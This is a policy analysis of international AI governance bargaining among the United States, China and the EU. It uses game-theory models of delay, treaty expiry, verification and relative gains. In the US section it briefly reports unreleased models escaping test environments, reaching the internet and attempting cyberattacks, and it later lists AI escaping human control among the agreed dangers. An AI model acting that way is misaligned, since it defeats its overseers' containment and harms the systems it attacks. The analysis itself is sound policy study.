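| Cost of no agreement, as its leaders see it | Low | Moderate | High |
| How long it expects today's rules to bind | A few years | Decades | Indefinitely, but with amendments |
| Future bargaining strength, as its leaders see it | Growing | Growing | Shrinking, unless it builds much more compute |
| Stability of policy across governments | Low | High on goals, lower on tactics | Moderate |

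### The United States

The White House sees global rules mainly as a burden, as its statement at the Indian summit in February showed. A government with that view loses little without common rules and may even prefer to have none. The United States is also ahead, and the analyst Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that its best laboratories lead by six to nine months.

The losses from waiting may be higher than officials think. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes incidents in which unreleased models escaped from isolated test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for slower development. But governments decide how long to hold out based on the losses they perceive. In the 90/10 dispute, with a discount rate of 0.1, the mean delay is 6.7 years if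 each side puts its yearly loss at 0.5, and 13 years if each puts it at 0.2.

Washington probably expects to negotiate from greater strength later. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts the American lead over China at nine months, up from between three and six, after Washington tightened restrictions on smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models to train Chinese ones. If Washington thinks these restrictions are working, it has reason to let them continue.

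Other states cannot easily predict American policy. When Washington dropped the Biden administration's chip caps in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found competing factions within the administration and few signals of what would come next. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the decision to sell H20 chips to China a sharp break with earlier controls, and Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes an "erratic, deal-driven approach". Trump's term ends in January 2029. A partner that expects his successor to abandon his agreements would count on only about two years of benefits from a deal with him, so it would have less reason to fight over the terms but also less to gain from American promises.

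### China

China can gain a lot from AI without matching the best American models. According to Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (2026), Beijing is relying on "good-enough" AI spread widely through factories, logistics and clinics. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds Chinese developers competing on measures other than frontier performance. China therefore loses less without a deal on the most advanced models. It still loses from the lack of an agreement on chips, because American controls limit how many it can buy and rent.

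Beijing also has reason to think its position will improve. Enodo Economics cites reports from July that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion lithography machines, which can print many of the chips that ordinary AI needs. The machines remain unproven at commercial scale.

China seems to be planning for the long term. Its "AI Plus" plan sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, China founded WAICO as a permanent organisation, and no election will replace Xi. But Beijing does change tactics quickly. It suspended its rare earth controls within weeks of announcing them.

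A government that expects today's terms to last will resist any that keep it behind. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports Chinese experts' view that both sides of the American debate on slowing AI want to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its article summarizes one in China's state-run Global Times. State media are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately think, but Beijing is at least willing to circulate this view.

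### The European Union

The EU probably loses most by waiting. It has little AI compute, and its share will stay small unless it builds very quickly. Its companies also bear the costs of the AI Act, while many foreign competitors face lighter rules at home. As more of the world's AI industry grows elsewhere, companies have less need to adapt to European law.

The AI Act has no expiry date, but the EU amended it within two years of adopting it. Elections in 2029 will bring a new Parliament and Commission, but most of the 27 national governments will not change at the same time, so European policy will probably shift more gradually than American policy.

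The EU loses a lot by waiting, and it also risks exclusion because the United States and China can reach an understanding without it. It therefore has reason to accept compromises early. This may help explain why it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, although the vague text also committed it to little. But the EU's willingness to compromise can do little to shorten a dispute between the United States and China, because both governments appear to think they gain by waiting.

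### Two readings of AI's time horizon

The first AI rules may last for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years and is still in force. Technical standards can last as long because companies build their products around them. If AI rules follow this pattern, the winner of today's disputes will have better terms for decades, so it makes sense to hold out for them.

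On the other reading, AI will soon change so much that today's terms will stop mattering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

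Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one author's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. In November, the group saw a speed-up to which even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of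 the pace predicted in an earlier scenario by the same group, a figure later raised to 75 percent. None of the three powers has said that it shares the November forecast.

The two readings imply very different delays. Suppose governments discount the future by 0.02 a year for ordinary reasons, and add to that rate the yearly risk that advanced AI makes today's terms irrelevant. An even chance of that before 2028, the middle of the forecast range, means a constant yearly risk of about 0.61. The table uses the earlier example, in which each side loses 0.5 a year without a deal and a side that cheats gains 1.5 a year.

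| Average time that today's terms will matter | Total discount rate | Mean delay, 60/40 deals | Mean delay, 90/10 deals | Deals that would hold if detection takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.04 | 2.8 years | 17 years | Both |
| 10 years | 0.12 | 11 months | 5.6 years | Both |
| 20 months | 0.63 | 2 months | 13 months | Neither |

The short horizon makes bargaining quicker, but it also weakens enforcement. If cheating can go unnoticed for a year and the agreement will probably matter for less than two, both sides would cheat, and neither has a reason to bargain seriously. The delays in the last row apply only if the states can detect cheating faster. If they could detect it within six months, both kinds of deal would hold.

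Waiting should also do more harm as more dangerous systems approach. If each side's yearly loss rises from 0.5 to 2, the mean delay for the 90/10 deals in the last row falls from 13 months to under four. Both kinds of deal would also hold with a one-year detection lag, because a return to racing would be a harsher punishment. But a secret lead may also be worth more, and if the gain from cheating rises from 1.5 to 5, neither kind of deal holds.

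Advanced AI might also make early terms permanent instead of irrelevant. If whatever arrangement exists when it arrives, or the lack of one, lasts forever, the better deal becomes worth about 31 times as much. The loss from waiting also becomes 31 times as large, because each state risks never having a deal. These effects cancel, so the mean delay in the 90/10 dispute stays at 13 months. Long delays return only if the states expect to continue the same bargaining after advanced AI arrives.

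### How growing compute shortens an agreement's life

Even a pause that holds at first may fail later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop developing more capable AI while their stock of compute keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from learning from the leader and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If it waits until month 24 to resume, it has so much more compute that it needs only 5.7 months.

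The leader therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and respond, and both countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, they can sustain the pause until month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.9 months. After that, deterrence costs more than the pause is worth to at least one of them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If both countries also do matched, verified safety research, the pause can last until month 25.5.

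These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they are not forecasts. But giving China a more equal position could make a pause more acceptable to Beijing and also harder to enforce, because Washington would have less time to respond to a violation. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

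The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that a deal between the United States and China needs mutual self-interest, not trust. In Gan's model, self-interest is enough at first but stops being enough as compute grows, unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

### Waiting to grow stronger

A state may also wait because it expects to have more bargaining power later, whether or not it hopes the other side will give in. This expectation can prevent agreement even when states can divide the gains in any proportion.

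Suppose an agreement would produce total gains of 1 a year. China could get 30 percent of them by signing today or 50 percent by signing in three years, but it would lose 0.5 a year while it waited. At an annual discount rate of 0.1, signing today is worth 3 to China and waiting is worth 2.4, so it signs. At a rate of 0.02, signing today is worth 15 and waiting is worth 22, so it waits. The United States would then have to offer China at least 44 percent to get it to sign today.

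Suppose the United States also thinks it is growing stronger and expects its share to rise from 70 to 80 percent. At a discount rate of 0.02, it would demand at least 72 percent today. The two governments' demands would then add up to 116 percent, so no deal could satisfy both, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the future. At a rate of 0.1, they would accept 46 and 24 percent and could easily agree. Optimism is therefore a bigger obstacle to a deal when governments give more weight to the future.

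Enodo Economics believes that neither the United States nor China will sign an agreement that locks in the other's advantage. The United States leads in frontier models and China hopes to lead in putting AI to use, so each may be optimistic for a different reason. A negotiator could not correct that optimism just by showing both governments the same test scores.

Uncertainty about who will win can also make an early deal easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could promise now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever of them develops superintelligence first. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, because the first portion protects a country's basic interests and so matters more than the last. Once one side has won, it no longer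 has a reason to offer such a deal, and it may have no reason to honour one it made earlier. The proposal therefore needs a way to bind the winner, and the threat of retaliation cannot do this if the loser has become too weak to retaliate.

### Agreements that expire

A state may accept a bad deal for five years even if it is reluctant to accept one forever. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos finds that states unsure how an agreement will divide the gains are more likely to limit its duration and plan to renegotiate it. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Her *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) treats a limited duration as insurance against unpredictable events, and finds support for this in a random sample of agreements across four fields.

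*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) applies similar reasoning to rising powers. A state that expects to become stronger gives up future opportunities by binding itself, so it will often ask for a larger share or an easier exit. In the earlier example, China would immediately sign for 30 percent if it could renegotiate after three years. The United States would then lose some of the advantage it had gained.

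*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

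Putting an expiry date on agreements could shorten the delay. In the model, if every agreement lasts *L* years and the states then start afresh, the prize falls from (*x* − *y*)/*r* to (*x* − *y*)(1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r*. With a discount rate of 0.02, five-year agreements reduce the mean delay in the 90/10 dispute from 33 years to about three.

But the states have to fight over the terms again each time an agreement expires. They would spend about two-fifths of the time without an agreement, and each would still do no better on average than if it had conceded on the first day. People outside the negotiations benefit because rules exist sooner. Keeping the old terms in force during renegotiation would avoid the gaps, but the state that likes those terms would then have no reason to give them up. The first agreement would effectively be permanent, and the delay before reaching it would return to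 33 years.

Expiry dates also have practical drawbacks. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse can prepare to expand as soon as it does, and that the expiry gives them a date to lobby around. Five years is much longer than the pause in Gan's example could last, though a training limit differs from a complete pause. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and a five-year extension. Russia suspended its participation during the extension, and the treaty has since expired.

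States must also learn from an agreement's first period for renegotiation to improve it. Koremenos finds that renegotiation is less valuable when outside events make it hard to tell how an agreement is working. That could be a serious problem for AI agreements. If cyberattacks fell after a deal, governments might not know whether the deal or better defences had caused the drop.

Finally, states can argue about the duration itself. According to *The Continent of International Law*, a later book by Koremenos, negotiators were still working on the NPT's duration six years after talks began. The book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause, so states may also have to bargain over who can leave and with how much notice.

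### Smaller agreements

Governments can instead start with subjects where the terms matter little to either side, such as the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. In the model, replacing a 90/10 dispute with a 60/40 one cuts the mean delay to one-sixth.

But a small agreement can make a larger one less urgent. Suppose the channel prevents some accidental crises and so lowers each side's loss from having no wider agreement from 0.5 to 0.3. At a discount rate of 0.1, the mean delay before the wider agreement rises from 6.7 to 10 years. Governments may reasonably accept the longer delay, because preventing crises is valuable in itself.

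Separating the subjects also prevents trades between them. Fearon cites Keohane's argument that institutions help states by grouping issues, which makes it easier to compensate the losing side. For example, the United States might offer chips in return for Chinese limits on open models, but it cannot make that trade in talks that cover only incidents.

### Deadlines and threats

A credible deadline shortens negotiations, but it can also leave the states without an agreement, and that risk is greatest in the disputes where a deadline would save the most time. Suppose that in the 90/10 dispute, with a discount rate of 0.1, the states lose any chance of agreement after a year. If both states behave alike, neither concedes before the last day, because each hopes that the other will. On the last day, each concedes with a probability of 60 percent, and a coin toss settles the terms if both do.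 Both states do better on average than in an open-ended dispute, but there is a 16 percent chance that neither concedes and they lose the agreement. In the 60/40 dispute, where a deadline would save less time, that chance is only 1 percent.

No outside authority can impose a deadline on Washington and Beijing. The end of Trump's term works as a deadline only if both governments think his successor will not make a deal. If either expects better terms under the next president, it has a reason to wait.

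Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual agreement to slow AI. If this raised China's yearly loss from having no agreement from 0.5 to 1.5, the mean delay in the 90/10 dispute would fall from 6.7 years to 3.6. But the United States would also lose trade, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. The threat would also support the view in Chinese state media that slowing AI is a way to contain China.

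The arrival of much more capable AI could end the chance to negotiate. This risk would push both governments to settle sooner, as a higher discount rate would, but only if both took seriously the forecasts that such AI will arrive soon. Because nobody knows when it will arrive, neither government would have a deadline to wait for.

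## Whether disagreement over terms is the main obstacle

Fearon's model can explain a delay only if each state prefers the other's terms to no agreement. Governments seldom say whether they do, so the third column of this table is an inference from what they have signed, refused and bought.

| Subject of the dispute | Who gains from each outcome | Would each side take the other's terms over none? | What happened |
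|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Strict rules suit firms that already follow the AI Act, and light rules suit American developers | EU: perhaps. United States: apparently not | Few countries copied the Act, and the EU postponed part of it |
| Management standards (EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001) | Each saves money for companies that already use it | Probably yes, on both sides | Both remain in use, with a mapping between them |
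| Main forum | Developing countries have a majority at the UN, China hosts WAICO and Washington leads Pax Silica | The EU and China accept the UN. The United States rejects both the UN and WAICO | Three forums, with some shared members |
| Chips for China | Sales bring America revenue and China compute, while limits protect America's lead and Huawei's market | Only in part, because each side restricts the trade | Washington allowed H200 sales, and Beijing held up most of the chips |
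| Benefits in return for safety rules | Recipients gain from aid without conditions, and providers gain from conditions | Unknown, because no power has made a large offer | Aid and sales, but no common safety rules |
| US-China incident channel | Both, about equally | Yes | Matching written texts |
| US-China limits on advanced AI | A ceiling helps China, and a speed limit or a freeze on chips helps the United States | Unknown, because neither has published terms | Talk of guardrails, without details |

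The battle of the sexes game best fits the dispute over management standards. Each side could live with the other's standard, and they disagree mainly about who should pay to change. It also fits the choice of forum among countries that accept the UN but would prefer a smaller group of their own. It does not fit a general AI law if Washington would really rather have no shared law than Europe's.

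Nobody can yet say whether the game describes the problem of agreeing limits on advanced AI. Disagreement over terms has probably not held up those limits so far, because the United States and China have not yet argued over terms in public. Four other explanations could account for the delay, or for the disputes higher up the table.

### The case for deadlock

American officials object to global governance itself, whatever its terms. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance "must be local" and described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Redrafting a framework could not meet that objection, because a weak framework would be symbolic and a strong one would take decisions away from national governments.

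Chatham House gives a reason to believe him. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind itself by treaty because it is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them whenever it likes. This slightly overstates the case, since a treaty could also restrain Chinese developers, whom American law cannot reach directly. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* had already made a broader argument while the AI Act was still a draft, that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it.

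A state holding out for better terms will eventually accept, whereas a state in deadlock will refuse even terms rewritten in its favour. The United States has moved from refusal to acceptance at least twice. At the G7 in 2019, it blocked a Canadian and French plan for an international panel on AI, and the talks moved to the OECD (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). It joined the resulting Global Partnership on AI the following year. In 2025 it declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit, but in 2026 it signed the Delhi Declaration, as did China, the EU and the rest of the G7.

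The Delhi text refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks and concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature might show some openness to such cooperation. The signature is weak evidence of how the United States would treat binding rules, because a government could sign the declaration without giving anything up. The United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel, which cannot even recommend policies, so weakening a proposal does not always win American support.

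A better test would be to offer Washington a binding agreement on American terms, which no government has done. An executive order of June 2026 could supply the terms. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the order tells federal agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme in which developers would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Other countries could promise to run the same scheme, using American tests, and ask Washington only to promise to keep its own. If Washington still refused, deadlock would be the best explanation.

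A payment may resolve even a real deadlock over a text. If a common framework is worth 3 a year to the other powers together and −1 to the United States, the United States will refuse to join without payment, but any payment between 1 and 3 would leave both sides better off. They would then be arguing over the amount, which is a distributional conflict. Lutnick's offer to cut steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU weakened its digital laws shows that the administration does trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. The deadlock would remain if the United States lost more than the others gained, or if they had nothing it wanted.

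Deadlock best explains why the United States rejects UN governance and has not matched the AI Act. It explains US dealings with China less well, because the same administration has set up a dialogue with China and talked about joint guardrails.

### Cheating that nobody could detect

A limit on advanced AI would be of little use if neither side could check the other's compliance. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The Soviet Union refused inspectors in the 1950s for a similar reason. If both governments expect a limit to fail, the selection effect in Fearon's model would explain the lack of proposals.

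Deadlock over terms and fear of cheating would both explain the absence of serious talks, so that absence alone cannot show which is the obstacle, but a change in monitoring could. If the obstacle is fear of cheating, serious talks should begin once monitoring improves, as they did when satellites made it possible to count missiles. AI has had no such breakthrough, so this prediction has not yet been tested. Monitoring may even have become harder in 2026, as developers learned to train leading models with less computation.

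Existing disputes offer a weaker test, because they differ in how visible cheating would be and in how much the choice of terms matters.

| | Cheating is easy to see, or gains little | Cheating is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **The choice of terms matters little** | Incident channel: agreed in writing | Human control of military decisions: only the American side reports an agreement |
| **The choice of terms matters a lot** | Standards and forums: open disputes | Limits on advanced AI: no published proposals |

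Disagreement over terms and fear of cheating each seem able to prevent a written agreement without the other. States have not settled their disputes over standards and forums, although cheating would be easy to spot because anyone can see which standard a law cites and which meetings a minister attends. Washington and Beijing have not written down their understanding on military AI, although its terms would apply equally to both. But there are only one or two cases of each kind, and American hostility to the UN complicates the forum case.

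The September 2026 trade deal belongs in the same category as standards and forums because customs officials can observe tariffs. The two governments still reached agreement because an equal split was easy to define.

Fear of cheating best explains why text on military AI is missing. It probably also helps explain why nobody has proposed a cap on training or capability, though other explanations also fit that case.

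### Gains that a rival could use later

States have more reason to fear a rival's relative gains in AI than in trade if the rival could turn its larger share into a permanent advantage. According to Chatham House, the main prize in the competition between the United States and China is artificial general intelligence (usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks) or superintelligence. Either would promise "a national strategic advantage that its rivals could not match".

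As Fearon points out, this is a commitment problem, and retaliation may not solve it once a state has fallen too far behind. Better inspections would not help much either, because the leading state could comply with every term of the agreement and use its gains afterwards.

A simple calculation shows when the fear rules out every deal. Suppose an agreement produces total gains of 1. State A receives *s* and state B receives 1 − *s*, and each subtracts the other's gain multiplied by a weight *w*. A accepts if *s* − *w*(1 − *s*) is at least zero, and B accepts if (1 − *s*) − *ws* is at least zero. Together these conditions require

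*w*/(1 + *w*) ≤ *s* ≤ 1/(1 + *w*).

If *w* is zero, both states accept any division. For both to accept when *w* is 0.5, A's share must lie between a third and two-thirds, and when it is 0.8, between 44 and 56 percent. Some division satisfies both unless *w* is greater than 1, meaning that each state minds its rival's gain more than it values its own.

At lower weights, then, relative gains block a deal only when the states cannot divide the benefits evenly enough. With a weight of 0.5, for example, two states would both accept a 60/40 split, but they would reach no agreement if their only options were 80/20 and 70/30.

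Fearon allows one exception, which is that states that are very averse to risk and unsure how much each would gain might prefer no agreement to any division. AI could be such a case, because nobody knows how much a given number of chips will add to a country's military power in five years. An equal split of chips could turn out to be very unequal in its effects, and a cautious government might refuse it for that reason alone.

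A state that fears its rival's relative gains should refuse exchanges that strengthen that rival, however profitable they are. American chip controls partly match this prediction, since American companies lose sales because of them, but the H200 deal suggests that Washington will allow exports of some chips if it gets enough in return. China's reluctance to import those chips may come from a related fear of depending on its rival, or from ordinary industrial policy.

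Concern about relative gains best explains the controls on the most advanced chips. It would also be a serious obstacle to limits on advanced AI if either government came to believe that a small lead could become permanent. It explains very little about management standards, which neither side could use to threaten the other.

### Forums that agree on aims

Perhaps states do not need to settle on one set of rules. The best-known evidence for this view is a Bennett School paper, *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), which draws on 1,041 policy documents from the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the Asia-Pacific group APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. Turobov found that these bodies had similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers. He had expected competition between the United States and China to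 have split them into camps.

The documents come from two studies. Bennett School of Public Policy (2024) covered 714 documents from the UN, the OECD, the WTO and NATO. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, added 327 that the other four bodies published between 2015 and 2024. For these 327, the researchers had a language model label the topics in each document, checked the quotations by hand, grouped the labels into themes and mapped which bodies shared them. They counted a theme for a body only if it came up at least eight times. All four bodies shared ten themes, including education, gender equality, work and climate policy.

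The bodies pursue these aims by different means. For example, both want AI decisions to be open to challenge, but ASEAN wants people to know when a system has affected a decision about them, while APEC relies more on human officials who keep the final say. Turobov calls such arrangements functionally equivalent and argues that governments should judge each other's rules by their results. He expects the similarity to last because it comes from shared problems rather than a treaty that a new government could abandon. Critics call this a euphemism for fragmentation. Turobov and colleagues reply that plural systems, unlike fragmented ones, can work together by translating between their rules.

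CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) also finds broadly the same policy objectives in every jurisdiction it studied, although each ranks them differently. GCSP sees governments coming to agree on four extreme dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. It adds that South Korean law and a Chinese framework both use a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ operations to identify the most powerful models, and that a draft American bill would set a comparable one.

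The Bennett evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of documents. Counting how often a theme appears does not show that two bodies agree about it. The African Union wants control over African data and APEC wants data to cross borders freely, yet both positions count as interest in data governance. The bodies are also not independent, because their memberships overlap. Nine of APEC's 21 members are also in the G20, seven are in ASEAN, and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023. The newer set of documents ends in 2024, before Pax Silica and WAICO existed.

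National AI strategies show less agreement where it matters most, among the countries that build the most advanced models. In Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026), J.P. Singh describes a statistical analysis of the topics in these strategies, which more than 70 countries have published. EU countries have similar strategies, as do Latin American ones. The strategies of the United States and China, the two leading developers, resemble no others, and both focus mainly on global dominance, research and scientific expertise. Other countries may be converging without these two.

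Agreement on aims also cannot show that terms are unimportant, because distributional conflict arises among states that share an aim but prefer different terms. The importance of terms depends on how much harm is done by having several sets of rules. If there is none, states can be expected to join rival forums freely and accept each other's rules without much trouble.

Some states join rival forums. ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. But none of these arrangements demands much yet, so it is easy to take part in several. Accepting another country's rules has proved harder. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a country once it judges that country's protections adequate, and Turobov and colleagues count only 16 such decisions seven years after the EU's data protection law took effect. They blame the EU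 for demanding laws too similar to its own. If they are right, differences between rules will cause difficulties as long as regulators refuse to treat those rules as equivalent.

The idea of harmless plurality best explains why three forums can coexist without a crisis. It also fits subjects such as education and farming, where one country's choice of rules has little effect on other countries.

### What fragmentation costs and what it saves

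Cihon and colleagues compared central and fragmented governance using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. A central institution can prevent one agreement from undermining another. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to chemicals called HFCs. These turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to correct the conflict with climate policy. A single institution also saves poorer countries the expense of sending experts to many meetings.

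However, central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent, and in the Uruguay Round it took 125 parties 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. A badly designed institution may also be hard to replace, which Cihon and colleagues consider worse than fragmentation. Strict rules can drive away the most powerful states. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval.

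Fragmentation lets states choose the forum that suits them. This can get around an obstructive government, as when campaigners for a ban on landmines left a stalled UN process and got a treaty elsewhere. But it mostly helps powerful states. Rich countries, for example, moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. Having several forums therefore leaves the conflict over terms in place and can give the most powerful states another way to win it.

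Many countries have had no part in the existing arrangements. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred others belonged to none. Attendance has since improved, with 163 countries sending delegations to Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but that meeting could not make rules.

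CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* recommends accepting different national rules for how people use AI, and treats those rules separately from the politics of chips and data centres. The distinction is useful because differing rules do much less harm than missing ones. Suppose developers in each of two countries have a 4 percent chance a year of causing an accident that harms the whole world, and strict rules would cut that to 1 percent. If both countries adopt strict rules, the combined annual risk is about 2 percent, even if their rules are very different. If only one does, it is about 5 percent.

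Cihon and colleagues propose judging a fragmented system by whether its rules contradict each other, whether its institutions coordinate, and whether new institutions fill the gaps. As of late 2026, AI governance does fairly well on the first two. Companies can usually satisfy more than one set of rules, and European and international standards bodies share work. But no forum has produced binding international limits on the most advanced models. Cihon and colleagues doubt that a central institution would necessarily do better, since the underlying problem may be geopolitical. Chesterman adds that private companies make many of the decisions that international limits would cover, including what to build and when to release it, so an agreement among governments would also have to bind those companies.
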